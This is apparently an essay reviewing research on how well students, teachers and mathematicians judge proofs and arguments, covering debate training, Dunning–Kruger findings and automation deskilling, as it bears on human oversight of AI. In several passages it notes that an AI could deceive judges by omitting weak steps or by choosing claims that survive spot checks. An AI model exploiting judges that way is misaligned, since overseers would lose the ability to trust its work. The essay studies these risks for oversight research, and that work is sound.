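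Having worked on the theorem could also mislead readers. One of the two provers had made a false start before finding her proof. When she read argument (a), she decided that its author was "doing it the way I wanted to" and had proved the converse. Selden and Selden think she was reading her own false start into the argument. She may have been closer to right than they allow, since their own analysis also finds that the argument's author applied to n an assumption that was only about n².

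Most of the mistakes students noticed were local, such as a letter used for two different numbers. In (a), they spent much of their time on a line of bad algebra that doesn't affect whether the conclusion follows. One student read (a) for 15 minutes and decided it was a proof apart from a slip in notation. The student who still accepted (d) at the end wrote that it was the easiest of the four to understand.

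When the interviewer asked how they read proofs, the students said they went step by step, made sure everything had support and tried examples, though few tried any during the interview. People who run oversight experiments often ask judges to explain their decisions, and answers like these would have made the students look more reliable than they were.

Alcock and Weber found a larger gap between verdicts and reasons in another 2005 study. They showed 13 undergraduate mathematics majors a flawed proof in real analysis, the branch of mathematics behind calculus. According to Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, six students rejected it, but only two of them for a legitimate mathematical reason. Verdict accuracy was therefore 46%, and error identification was 15%. Because the students judged only one argument, and it was flawed, verdict accuracy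 may partly reflect how willing they were to reject arguments in general. Error identification is harder to inflate this way because students also have to say what is wrong. Doctors and programmers showed the same weakness with the flawed solutions described earlier.

People's reasons for their verdicts matter if developers train an AI on those verdicts. A student who rejects a flawed proof because she dislikes its notation gives the right verdict this time, but an AI trained on her verdicts would learn to improve its notation.

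Practicing and future teachers have similar trouble, though marking proofs is or will be part of their job. Weber summarizes a 2002 study by Eric Knuth, who interviewed 16 highly qualified high school mathematics teachers and found that many would accept flawed arguments as proofs. In 1989, Martin and Harel found that future elementary school teachers often judged a proof by its format, accepting flawed arguments set out in the traditional two columns and rejecting valid ones written as paragraphs.

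### Flaws that get through

Inglis and Alcock cite a 2010 study in which Weber found that few of the successful undergraduates he tested thought examples could prove a general claim, but many accepted invalid deductive arguments. Most of them knew what kind of argument a proof requires, so their mistakes came from being unable to check such an argument reliably.

A larger study in Turkey allows a comparison of different flaws. In *Proof construction and evaluation practices of prospective mathematics educators*, İmamoğlu and Yontar Toğrol (2015) asked 93 first-year and 82 final-year students to prove some simple statements. About 55 of the final-year students also judged proofs that first-year students had written. One statement was that if the square of a natural number is even, then the number is even.

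Final-year students found it easiest to judge an attempt that just listed examples, such as 4 and 2, or 16 and 4, and 69% received full marks for judging it. They found it hardest to judge an attempt that left out a crucial justification. It went from n² = 2k to the conclusion that k must be even because 2k is a square, with no explanation of why this follows. Only 18% pointed out what was missing.

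Another attempt used mathematical induction to prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n². A proof by induction has to show first that the claim holds for the first number, and second that whenever it holds for one number it also holds for the next. This attempt left out the first part, which is usually trivial to check but still necessary. For example, the claim that n = n + 1 is false for every number, but it passes the second part because adding 1 to both sides gives n + 1 = n + 2. Only 13% of the students said that the omission made the proof invalid, and about 30% mentioned it without drawing that conclusion.

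Weber and Alcock's account of warrants would predict these results. A reader can test a written step, but to catch a missing one she first has to realize that it should be there. An AI would therefore be more likely to get a bad argument past a judge by leaving out the weak step than by disguising it.

Students' results on the converse error differed by degree program. The table shows how many final-year students made the error in their own proofs, and how many received full marks for judging an argument that contained it.

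| Final-year students | Proved the converse themselves | Full marks for judging it |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0% | 100% |
| Future secondary school teachers | 21% | 58% |
| Future primary school teachers | 46% | 13% |

Among the future primary school teachers, 64% said the argument established the original statement. The groups were small, and the future primary teachers had taken fewer mathematics courses than the others. İmamoğlu and Yontar Toğrol don't report whether the people who made the error were the ones who accepted it.

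The result for induction was different. Two thirds of the final-year students used it in their own proofs about odd numbers, and İmamoğlu and Yontar Toğrol note that most of them included the base case. Many of those who judged the incomplete attempt must therefore have known how to supply the missing step, even though they didn't object to its absence. They may have thought it was too easy to need stating. So being able to write a correct proof doesn't guarantee that someone will notice when part of another person's proof is missing.

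Tests of logic outside mathematics also use the converse error. For example, "if it rained, the grass is wet" and "the grass is wet" don't imply that it rained. Alcock, Bailey and colleagues (2014), in *The ability to reject invalid logical inferences predicts proof comprehension*, tested undergraduates on such inferences and then gave them an unfamiliar proof to read. Students who were better at rejecting the invalid inferences understood the proof better and did better in their mathematics courses. Skill at accepting a valid but less obvious inference (the grass is dry, so it didn't rain) predicted neither. The result suggests that readers of mathematics depend more on rejecting invalid inferences than on recognizing every valid one, though the study measured how well students understood a proof, not how well they could check one.

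### Where students and mathematicians look

Inglis and Alcock compared 18 first-year students with 12 research mathematicians at Loughborough University in England. The students had strong school grades and had completed two semesters of courses that included proofs. Everyone read six arguments, including the four from Selden and Selden's study, on a screen while hidden cameras recorded their eye movements.

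The fifth derived the integral of 1/x from the formula for integrating other powers of x. The sixth was a purported proof that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, as 5, 13 and 17 do. Assume there are finitely many such primes, multiply them all together and add 4. The result also leaves a remainder of 1. The next step is that every number that leaves a remainder of 1 is divisible by a prime that does so too. But none of the listed primes divides the result, since any that did would also have to divide 4, and this is a contradiction. The theorem is true and nearly every step is sound, but the step about prime divisors is false, because 9 leaves a remainder of 1 and its only prime factor, 3, does not.

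| Argument | Mathematicians who accepted it | Students who accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| (a), many errors | 0 of 12 | 9 of 18 |
| (b), the proof | 7 of 12 | 11 of 18 |
| (c), missing reason | 5 of 12 | 4 of 18 |
| (d), the converse | 0 of 12 | 11 of 18 |
| Integral of 1/x | 6 of 12 | 11 of 18 |
| Infinitely many primes | 0 of 12 | 8 of 18 |

Inglis and Alcock consider three of these arguments clearly mistaken, namely (a), (d) and the one about primes. The students accepted those three 28 times out of 54 (52%), and accepted (b) 61% of the time. If (b) counts as valid, their d′ was only about 0.2, so they could barely tell valid arguments from invalid ones. Nobody asked them questions as they read, and their results are closer to the first judgments in Selden and Selden's interviews than to the last.

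The mathematicians were no more willing than the students to accept (b), but unlike the students, they never accepted an argument with a clear mistake. The eight mathematicians in Weber's study, who judged the same three arguments, never did either, so the two groups together were correct in all 60 of these judgments. This shows that the mistakes were plain to readers with enough skill, but not how well people judge arguments they couldn't have produced, because the mathematicians could easily have proved the n² theorem.

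Students and mathematicians took about the same time overall. Students spent 55% of their reading time looking at formulae, compared with 45% for mathematicians, though both groups spent about six minutes on them. The mathematicians spent longer on the words, which mostly express the logical connections.

Mathematicians also moved their eyes between lines about 50% more often than students did, mainly between neighboring lines. For the argument about primes, Inglis and Alcock counted how often each reader went from a line to the one before it and back again. On average, mathematicians did this 14.9 more times for steps that needed a warrant than for steps that didn't, while students did it 5.0 more times.

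Since students also looked back more where a warrant was needed, Inglis and Alcock suggest that students may notice the gaps but put less effort into filling them. If so, training them to explain each step to themselves might help. But eye movements don't show whether a reader found the warrant. Some students may have stopped looking because they didn't know enough number theory to find it, and extra effort wouldn't help them much.

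The recordings also contradict what some experts have said about how they read. Mathematicians in Weber's study said they skimmed a proof for its structure before checking the details. In Inglis and Alcock's recordings, the mathematicians first looked at the last line, on average, halfway through their reading time, so they had not skimmed ahead. One of them said afterwards that she normally scans a proof first, but her eye movements showed no initial scan.

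### When experts disagree

Selden and Selden wrote that mathematicians agree remarkably well on whether such arguments are proofs, but their study tested only students. When Weber showed the same four arguments to eight mathematicians, all of them rejected (a) and (d), and seven accepted (b). On (c), the argument with the missing reason, five said it was invalid, two said it was valid, and one said its validity depended on the course.

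All eight mathematicians agreed on the mathematics and noticed that a standard theorem about primes would fill the gap. But they didn't know whether the class had proved that theorem, and some pointed out that the exercise would be pointless if it had. One mathematician said the argument would be fine coming from Weber but perhaps not from a student.

The even split over the integral of 1/x is harder to interpret. One mathematician objected that the proof doesn't define logarithms or the exponential function, so it is unclear which facts it can use without proof. Another thought it was probably valid but had "a lot of assumptions" hidden in it. Perhaps some readers saw a problem that the others missed, in which case a short discussion would have settled the disagreement. Or they may have applied different standards of rigor. Inglis and Alcock didn't have the mathematicians discuss the proof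 with each other, which might have shown which explanation is right.

These disagreements are about how much an author may leave unsaid, not whether a false step is true. They still affect how researchers can score a judge. A student who rejects (c) agrees with most of the mathematicians in both studies, but she may reject it because she doesn't know the theorem that fills the gap. This could be why students in Inglis and Alcock's study accepted (c) less often than mathematicians did.

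### How mathematicians check a step

Weber's mathematicians also judged harder arguments that might appear in a journal for a general mathematical audience, and they thought aloud as they read. On 225 occasions, one of them came to a claim that a reader could reasonably judge. They accepted 122 of these claims without comment, rejected 20 and could not decide about 6. In the other 77 cases they had doubts at first and then found a reason to accept the claim:

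| Reason for accepting the claim | Cases |
|---|---|
| A small proof of their own | 15 |
| An informal argument | 33 |
| Examples | 19 |
| Other | 10 |

Experts therefore construct parts of proofs as they check, as Selden and Selden said, but usually not in full. One mathematician wanted to know whether a number that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 can be a perfect square. He squared 5, 6, 7 and 8, saw that the remainders were always 0 or 1, tried 24 as well, and correctly accepted that it cannot. Another accepted a true claim about all even powers of 3 after checking only 3².

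Weber thinks such shortcuts work because mathematicians know when they can trust them. The mathematician who squared the numbers said he used examples here because the topic was number theory, and that they would be less useful in topology, his own field. A layperson can copy the method but doesn't know when to trust it.

Examples are also weaker evidence when the author wants to mislead. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39 but fails at 40, where it gives 41 × 41. People who make honest mistakes don't usually choose false claims that survive the first 40 checks, but an AI that had learned how judges check could choose such claims.

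Even these mathematicians, none of whom specialized in number theory, reached the limits of what they could verify. One of the harder arguments was a short published proof about odd perfect numbers (a perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3). Four accepted it, three could not decide, and one thought it was probably valid but wanted more time. Nobody wrongly rejected it. They could say "I don't know" instead of guessing, whereas many oversight experiments make the judge choose a side.

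Six of the eight mathematicians also said they would check a colleague's proof differently from a student's. Four said they were quicker to assume a strange step was wrong if a student had written it, and would work harder to make sense of it if a colleague had. One said he often doesn't read the proofs in journal papers if he is already convinced of the result. Weber and Mejia-Ramos, in *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (2011), list relying on the authority of other readers as one of three ways mathematicians approach a proof, along with reading line by line and reading in larger blocks.

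Giving an author the benefit of the doubt saves a lot of time when the author is competent and honest. But a judge who does the same for a very able AI may supply her own justification for a step that has none, or blame herself for not following it.

### Proofs written by AI

The students' arguments in these studies often looked like students' work. Argument (a) is so muddled that one student dismissed it as "a bunch of nothing". *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that language models write fluent mathematical prose whether or not the reasoning holds. Readers of that prose therefore can't rely on muddled writing to alert them to bad reasoning. The paper recommends that graduate programs explicitly assess students' judgment, including whether they can tell if a proof proves the stated result. Most of Selden and Selden's students at first failed to do this with argument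 (d).

Students also have little practice judging proofs, because they usually read correct ones. In the University of Cambridge's *ChatGPT seemed to think on the fly*, the education researcher Stylianides points out that students can't assume an AI's proofs are valid, as they can with those in a good textbook. A computer can check a proof written in a formal language, but checking one in ordinary prose still takes a reader who can fill in the gaps.

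There is far less evidence on how well students judge AI-written proofs than on how well they judge each other's. In *ChatGPT in Geometry Class*, a teacher who blogs as MrHonner describes giving a class several "proofs" by ChatGPT, including a faulty one that the diagonals of a rectangle are equal. Several students said it sounded correct until they looked more closely. MrHonner doesn't say how many others were fooled, and students have good reason to be suspicious when their teacher gives them a machine's proof to review.

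*Strategic genAI Use in Proving*, a poster from an education conference in April 2026, compared undergraduates who tried to prove something before seeing an AI's proof with others who used the AI from the start. Those who tried first revised their work more deeply and applied the ideas more flexibly elsewhere. In Selden and Selden's study, the two people who proved the theorem and the six who failed had also worked on it before judging other people's attempts. But the poster's comparison was about how students write proofs, so it does not establish whether trying first makes them better at catching an AI's mistakes.

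## Whether skill at producing arguments and skill at judging them go together

In Selden and Selden's interviews, the two students who had found a proof themselves also noticed the most in other people's proofs, but two students are too few to settle whether people who argue well also judge arguments well. Psychologists and education researchers have looked for this link in larger groups, either by measuring both skills in the same people or by training people in one skill and checking whether the other improved.

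If producing arguments and judging them are one skill, a judge who could never have produced an argument will probably judge it badly. If they are separate skills, she might judge it well, but then AI developers can't find good judges just by looking for people who argue well.

### A year of debating practice

Goldstein, Crowell and Kuhn (2009), in *What Constitutes Skilled Argumentation and How Does it Develop?*, studied pupils at an urban American middle school who took a philosophy class twice a week. The pupils debated social issues with a series of classmates who held the opposite view. The researchers focused mainly on direct rebuttal, attacking the reason an opponent has just given. Beginners tend to ignore that reason and offer a new one for their own side.

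One boy's opponent said that misbehaving students deserved another chance. The boy replied that the students had been misbehaving for a while and that this was unfair to classmates who wanted to learn. Later in the year, another opponent said that people shouldn't be allowed to sell a kidney because it is part of their body. This time the boy answered the opponent's point directly, asking why anyone should stop people who were generous enough to give up a body part.

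In September and again in May, the pupils argued one-on-one about capital punishment, which the class hadn't covered. By May, 35% of them used direct rebuttals more than a third of the time, compared with 13% of pupils who had instead discussed similar topics as a whole class.

To measure judging, Goldstein and colleagues built an online test in which each pupil argues with an imaginary friend called Lee. Lee makes a claim, the pupil picks the stronger of two replies, and Lee answers back. This goes on for three rounds on each of three topics. One reply in each pair is a direct rebuttal and the other isn't, and the researchers made the two about equally long, clear and plausible. In one item, Lee claims that released prisoners go back to crime because they can't find good jobs. Slightly reworded, the replies are:

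- A: Jails give prisoners training to help them find work afterwards.
- B: Old friends often push released prisoners back into crime.

A is right because it gives a reason to doubt what Lee said about jobs. B could be true without making Lee's claim any less likely.

| | Sixth graders, before the class | Seventh graders, after a year of it | Doctoral students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 92 | 63 | 37 |
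| Average score out of 9 | 5.66 | 6.17 | 7.46 |
| Share of choices that were right | 63% | 69% | 83% |
| Scored 8 or 9 | 21% | 24% | 54% |

Guessing would give an average of 4.5. A year of practice clearly improved the pupils' own arguments but produced at best a small gain in judging, since the difference between the sixth and seventh graders could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10). Goldstein and colleagues might have predicted the reverse, because in areas such as early language, children usually recognize a better form before they can produce it.

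The contrast is less sharp than it sounds. Given the published statistics, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 1.1 points, and 1.1 points would be more than half the gap between the sixth graders and the doctoral students. But the seventh graders were also a year older, which might explain even the small gain. And although 35% was a big improvement, most of the trained pupils still used direct rebuttals no more than a third of the time, so they had not mastered the skill they failed to recognize in others. Goldstein and colleagues also note that they did not match the two tests for content or difficulty.

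### Why judging might be harder than arguing

After the test, the researchers asked some pupils to explain their choices. One seventh grader who had picked B, the reply about old friends, said she knew about the pressure from experience because her father's best friend had been in jail twice. She had judged whether B was true, not whether it answered Lee.

In another item, Lee claims that students fail because they don't try hard enough to do well on tests. One pupil rejected the direct rebuttal, that some people are bad at tests however hard they work, because the pupil didn't believe it. Goldstein and colleagues treat this as the same mistake, but it may not be. A careful judge might also reject a rebuttal they thought rested on something false, because such a rebuttal wouldn't weaken the claim.

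In 2000, Kuhn and Felton had found something similar with single arguments. They gave eighth graders and adults two arguments that advertisements make teenagers start smoking, and asked which was better. One was that the smokers in advertisements look attractive, which explains how the claim could be true. The other was that smoking fell after cigarette advertisements left television, which is evidence that the claim is true. Eighth graders very often defended their choice by saying that the argument was correct. Few people of any age mentioned that an explanation may be only a theory, or that evidence may not show why something happens.

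Goldstein and colleagues conclude that judges, unlike people who are arguing, have to set aside whether they agree with the claim and with each reply, and ask only how the reply affects the claim. Someone arguing against a claim already opposes it, gives a reply that fits her beliefs, and wants to weaken the claim as much as possible. Pupils of this age also find it hard to think of several causes working together, so they may treat a second cause of crime as a reason to doubt the first.

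The researchers offered this explanation after seeing the results and write that it needs testing. It fits the experiments on belief bias but is harder to reconcile with Mercier's prediction that people are more careful with other people's arguments than with their own. The difference may arise because people in the puzzle experiments judged arguments against answers they had actually given, whereas Lee's opponents only had to imagine that they disagreed. The judge of an AI debate may have no opinion on the question, and would then lack the motive that, in both accounts, makes people look for flaws.

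### Correlations between writing and judging

If writing arguments and judging them depend on the same skill, people who do better at one should also do better at the other. A correlation measures how closely scores on two tests are related, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that one score exactly predicts the other.

*What do we really know about students' written arguments?* (Evagorou, Papanastasiou and Vrikki, 2023) reports a study of 246 pupils aged 11 to 14 in a large British city. Each pupil took one of two short tests, each with four questions, mostly about science. In the first two questions, pupils chose the most convincing argument or counterargument from a list of five, and in the other two they wrote one. Each chosen or written argument earned from 0 to 4 points, depending on whether it included evidence, a reason linking the evidence to the claim,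 and a rebuttal.

| Pair of tasks | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an argument, writing an argument | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Choosing an argument, writing a counterargument | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Choosing an argument, choosing a counterargument | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Choosing a counterargument, writing an argument | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Choosing a counterargument, writing a counterargument | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Writing an argument, writing a counterargument | 0.47 | 0.52 |

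Evagorou and colleagues conclude that choosing a convincing argument is a different kind of skill from the other three. But each test had only one question on this skill, and results on it were also unrelated to results on the other choosing question. If judging were a separate skill, the two should have been related. Instead, choosing a counterargument was almost as closely related to writing an argument as the two writing tasks were to each other. It seems more likely that the question about choosing a convincing argument was a poor measure, or that it depended on knowing facts such as what happens to the current in an electric circuit.

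The same study found that choosing was easier than writing, which would support the basic assumption behind scalable oversight. Part of the difference comes from the scoring. The five options were worth 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, so a pupil who chose at random would average 2, while a pupil who wrote nothing would get 0. In Test B, pupils averaged only 2.19 when choosing a counterargument. They averaged 2.50 when writing an argument about which rock was the hardest, a topic they had studied.

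In a larger study, *Measuring production and comprehension of written arguments in upper-elementary grades*, Reznitskaya and Wilkinson (2019) compared how well 504 fifth graders in Ohio and New Jersey wrote arguments with how well they understood them. For the writing task, pupils read a story about a boy whose classmate cheats in a race, then wrote a letter arguing for or against telling on the classmate. For the reading task, they read two characters' arguments about whether zoos are good for animals and listed each side's position and reasons.

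The correlation between the two scores was 0.33 in Ohio and 0.30 in New Jersey, so one score accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the other. Even this overlap may mostly reflect general reading ability, since both scores also correlated with a standard reading test, at between 0.28 and 0.47. The published figures imply a correlation of about 0.17 in Ohio and 0.22 in New Jersey among pupils with equal reading scores.

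However, the reading task doesn't measure evaluation, because a pupil could list every reason in the passage without noticing that one was bad. The writing scores depend largely on whether an essay contains the expected parts, although the researchers also gave scorers a list of acceptable reasons. Reznitskaya and Wilkinson mention that Chinn and colleagues showed that a seriously flawed argument against vaccination can score well on this kind of measure.

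A writing test would be a convenient way to find the unusually good judges Irving and Askell hoped for, but it would help only a little if the correlation between writing and judging skill were 0.3. The best quarter of writers would then have an average judging skill about 0.4 standard deviations above the mean, better than roughly 65% of people. With a correlation of 0.48, the highest between choosing and writing in the British study, the average for these writers would be better than about 73% of people.

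### What good judges have in common

Münchow, Richter and colleagues (2019), in *The ability to evaluate arguments in scientific texts*, measured evaluation more directly. Their Argument Judgement Test has 30 short arguments in two psychology texts, one about smoking and one about self-awareness. Ten of the arguments contain a common fallacy. For example, one explains that some people react more strongly to nicotine because they are more sensitive to it, which is circular. Readers mark each argument as plausible or implausible, then match the ones they rejected to fallacies on a list.

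The researchers gave the test to 225 students at two German universities. The students judged 74% of the arguments correctly. After the researchers dropped one ambiguous item, accepting every argument would have scored about 66%. The average d′ was 1.11, which is better than in the experiments on syllogisms, but the students correctly named only 36% of the fallacies. The table shows how strongly other measures were related to each result. A positive number means that the better judges had higher ability, better grades or a stronger belief.

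| | d′ | Naming the fallacy |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal intelligence | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Identifying the parts of an argument | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Believing that knowledge in psychology changes | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Average time spent on each argument | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Grades at university (77 students) | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Grades at the end of school | 0.03 | 0.20 |

Münchow and colleagues argue that evaluating arguments takes more than verbal intelligence, because scores on the test predicted university grades even after accounting for verbal intelligence and school grades. They suggest that students who think of knowledge as open to revision are more willing to put effort into evaluating arguments. The response times also suggest that effort matters. Students took longer over a fallacious argument when they correctly rejected it than when they accepted it, but they were faster on sound arguments when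 they answered correctly. Readers seem to accept an argument by default if they don't stop to look for a problem.

None of these measures involves producing an argument. Münchow and colleagues mention an earlier study in which first-year psychology students were worse than research psychologists at judging arguments and spotting fallacies. Researchers write arguments as part of their job, have read far more of them, and know more psychology, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these made them better judges.

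### Marking answers that come without reasons

In the best-known experiment on whether weak performers are weak judges, reported in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) gave 84 Cornell University students a grammar test with 20 questions. In each question, part of a sentence was underlined, and students decided whether it was correct or which of four rewordings should replace it. Four to six weeks later, the researchers brought back the 17 students in the bottom quarter, who had averaged 9.2 right answers, and the 19 in the top quarter, who had averaged 16.4. Each looked through five other students' tests and estimated how many answers were right.

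The top group's estimates had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, compared with 0.37 for the bottom group. The top group was off by about 1.8 points per test, and the bottom group by about 3.5.

Students then looked at their own tests again and re-rated their performance. The top group now ranked themselves higher, having seen how many mistakes others made. The bottom group scored at the 10th percentile on average but had put themselves at the 61st before the marking. After seeing tests better than their own, they did not lower their ratings and, if anything, raised them.

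Simple arithmetic predicts much of this. Suppose a student marks two tests by comparing them with her own answers, and people who get a question wrong are equally likely to pick any of the wrong options. One test has 10 right answers out of 20 and the other has 18. If the student is as accurate as the bottom group, she will on average give the second test only 2.6 points more than the first, although it deserves 8 more. If she is as accurate as the top group, she will give it 6.2 more. The weaker student would give a perfect test about 9 out of 20, because only about 9 of her own answers are right, and she would have no reason to think that the person who took it knew more than she did.

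The example shows why marking this test is so close to taking it, though real students presumably doubted some of their answers and changed their minds about a few. Taking the test was itself a kind of judging, since students only had to recognize the right wording. The tests they marked also contained no explanations, and in the group experiments described earlier, right answers hardly spread without discussion. Someone overseeing an AI usually has an explanation to read, which may help her, or may mislead her if the AI wrote it to persuade.

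Kruger and Dunning also tested whether teaching people to solve problems makes them better at marking answers. They gave 140 students ten versions of the Wason card task. Students in the bottom quarter solved 0.3 of the ten on average but thought they had solved 5.5. Half of the students, chosen at random, then spent about ten minutes on a booklet about how to test rules like those in the task, while the others did something unrelated. Afterwards, all the students marked each of their own answers right or wrong.

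Students in the bottom quarter who had read the booklet correctly marked 9.3 of their ten answers as right or wrong, while those who had not read it correctly marked 3.5. Nearly all their answers were wrong, so a student who marked every answer as wrong would have scored 9.7. But the booklet did not just make students doubt themselves, because students in the top quarter who read it had answered every question correctly and recognized 9.9 of their ten answers as right.

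Ten minutes of instruction improved judging dramatically, but a year of debate practice barely improved it. The booklet taught a method that solves every card problem and works equally well for finding an answer or checking one. No comparable method exists for deciding which reply to Lee is stronger.

### Failing to recognize better work

Dunning (2015) concluded in a later review, *On Identifying Human Capital*, that most people fail to recognize genius in others, as well as superior ideas. He called this the problem of the flawed evaluator, because people who judge expertise usually have gaps in their own. He also warned that relying on the "wisdom of crowds" can mislead an organization when too few of its members can identify the best idea. The marking example suggests that excellence is hard to see because, when an answer differs from the judge's own by being better, it looks to her like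 a mistake.

In *The Dunning–Kruger Effect*, Dunning (2011) described how he and Caputo asked graduate students in psychology to critique the methods of four studies and then rate how well they had done. The researchers varied how many flaws each student had to find. Students who missed more flaws rated themselves lower only after someone told them what they had missed. A judge who reports that she found no problems may therefore be equally confident whether there were none or several.

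Dunning also described a 2009 study of first-year nursing students who dressed a wound and then, with an instructor, watched a video of themselves doing it. On average, the students saw about three mistakes that could have contaminated the wound, while the instructors saw more than six. The students caught 92% of the mistakes with gloves that their instructors saw, but only 15% of those with swabs and 24% of those with cleaning solutions, even though they had enough skill to attempt the whole procedure.

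### What the statistical criticisms affect

The Dunning–Kruger effect usually means the finding that poor performers greatly overestimate themselves, but critics argue that much of it is a statistical artifact. According to Scientific American, in one of the original experiments, a 20-question logic test, the lowest quarter got about 10 right and the highest about 17, but both guessed about 14, so each group was off by only three or four questions. The contrast looks much bigger when students rank themselves against others, because most people think they are above average at most things.

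*The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation* objects that comparing overestimates with scores compares the score partly with itself, because an overestimate is a person's guess minus her score. If people's guesses were unrelated to their scores but varied just as much, low scorers would still guess too high on average and high scorers too low, and the correlation between overestimate and score would be about −0.71. This pattern therefore can't show that weak performers know less about their own performance than strong ones do, though it is compatible with nobody knowing much.

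Regression to the mean produces a similar pattern. Someone who comes last on a short test has probably had bad luck as well as little skill, so if she guesses her score from her usual performance, her guess will be too high.

These objections apply to the gap between people's self-ratings and their scores. They do not explain why weak students were worse at marking other people's tests, because that result does not involve self-ratings. Regression to the mean would, if anything, make the two groups of markers more alike. That result has other weaknesses. It comes from 36 students who marked five tests each, it was only just statistically significant, and it compares the top and bottom of the class without the middle half.

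The result of the card experiment also holds up, because the researchers chose at random who would read the booklet. The finding that weak students didn't lower their self-ratings is less certain. It compares two ratings by the same people, so the overlap between guess and score can't produce it, but the evidence is a lack of change among 17 students.

A 2025 study by Heck and colleagues avoided some of the problems with short tests. It found that tournament chess players remained overconfident despite years of accurate public feedback about their strength. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don’t Dent Positive Self-Assessments*, this may be the strongest evidence so far for the effect. But the study examined how players see themselves, not whether weak players can tell a good move from a bad one.

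Kruger and Dunning didn't think that judging and doing always go together. Some basketball coaches understand the game thoroughly but can't dunk, and art appraisers can evaluate calligraphy that their hands aren't steady enough to produce. These people have the knowledge and lack only the physical skill. In grammar and logic, Kruger and Dunning argued, knowing the rules is most of what it takes to perform well, so someone who performs badly will also judge badly. They added that people overestimate themselves only in areas where they know enough to think they can find an answer. Few people think they can translate Slovenian proverbs, for example. A layperson may realize that she can't check an advanced proof, while someone with two years of university mathematics may wrongly think she can.

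### What a correlation leaves open

A correlation between skill at producing arguments and skill at judging them shows whether better writers tend to be better judges, but not how well any of them judge. Suppose everyone in a group judges between 90% and 95% of arguments correctly, and the better writers are always the better judges. The correlation would be very strong, but even the worst writer would be an excellent judge. If everyone guessed instead, the correlation would be zero and the best writer would be no use as a judge.

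Imprecise tests also make correlations look too low. The usual formula is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

A test's reliability, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. It was about 0.55 for the two kinds of argument in the Argument Judgement Test. If a writing test had the same reliability, scores on the two tests would correlate at only about 0.55 even if the skills were identical, and an observed correlation of 0.3 would mean a true correlation of about 0.55 between the skills. So the low correlations among schoolchildren are not good evidence that judging and arguing are separate skills.

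The bigger difficulty is that almost everyone in these studies could produce something. The fifth graders could all attempt a letter, and the weakest grammar students still got nearly half the questions right. Predicting how someone with no production skill would judge means extending the trend beyond the people studied. Irving and Askell's threshold hypothesis is a specific reason to distrust such a prediction, since it implies that performance may change abruptly at some level of ability. If all the participants were above that level, or all below it, their scores would not show the change.

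The bottom quarter on the card task solved almost none of the ten problems. Without the booklet, they were worse than chance at marking their own answers, because they took wrong answers for right ones. But most people in Moshman and Geil's discussion groups, who heard reasons and could ask questions, got the same kind of problem right.

The card task is also simple enough that someone who follows the explanation can often solve the next problem herself. By the time she accepts the answer, she may already be able to produce it. A layperson would need years of study to reach that point with a research-level proof, and someone overseeing an AI has to give a verdict long before then.

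## What happens to judgement when people stop doing the work themselves

Researchers can test whether judging depends on doing by following people who lose the ability to do a task, or never develop it, because a machine does the task for them. This is more direct than comparing the arguing and judging skills of different people, which shows only whether the two are correlated. It also matches the situation of people who oversee AI, because someone who hands her work to an AI stops practicing it just as she becomes responsible for checking it.

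### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control. The operators' remaining job was to watch for faults and step in when something went wrong. Bainbridge argued that this job depends on skills operators had acquired by running the plant themselves.

An experienced plant operator can change a setting smoothly, with few actions, but she loses the fine timing this requires if she doesn't use it. When she takes over after months of watching, her clumsy adjustments may make the process swing back and forth, and she can't easily tell whether the plant has a fault or she has misjudged. She also takes over mainly when something unusual is happening, so she needs more skill than normal even though hers has declined.

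An operator's knowledge of the plant fades too, because people remember best what they use often. New operators may never acquire this knowledge, since it comes from acting on the plant and seeing the results. Bainbridge mentioned a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on skills their operators had learned under manual control, and that later operators would lack them. If so, the first years of automation make human supervision look more reliable than it will be later.

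Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not monitor effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge's most serious objection would apply even to a skilled and attentive operator. A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. The computer works faster and takes more factors into account, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. It is unclear why human judgment that wasn't good enough to make the decisions should be good enough to approve them. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". That is too strong for problems like factoring, where answers are easy to check, but many decisions are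 harder to check.

She suggested having the computer make decisions by methods and at a speed that the operator could follow, even if this was less efficient. She also recommended regular practice, by hand or on a simulator, although nobody can simulate unforeseen faults. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. Her paper is an argument based on earlier research and examples, and it doesn't estimate how fast supervision gets worse.

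### Lost skill, missing skill and inattention

A supervisor may miss a machine's mistake because they have lost the skill to find it, never had that skill, or have the skill but aren't using it. Only the first of these is deskilling. Not using a skill because the machine is usually right is a form of overreliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong.

Each explanation requires different evidence. To show that someone has lost a skill, researchers need her earlier results and a later test without the machine. To show that a machine kept people from learning, they need a comparison with similar people who learned without it. Inattention is the more likely explanation if people find the mistake when asked to look for it. Most studies can't fully separate these explanations, and most test only production or only evaluation.

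### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots until they were proficient at flying on instruments, stopped them from flying for four months, and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and recognizing abnormal situations.

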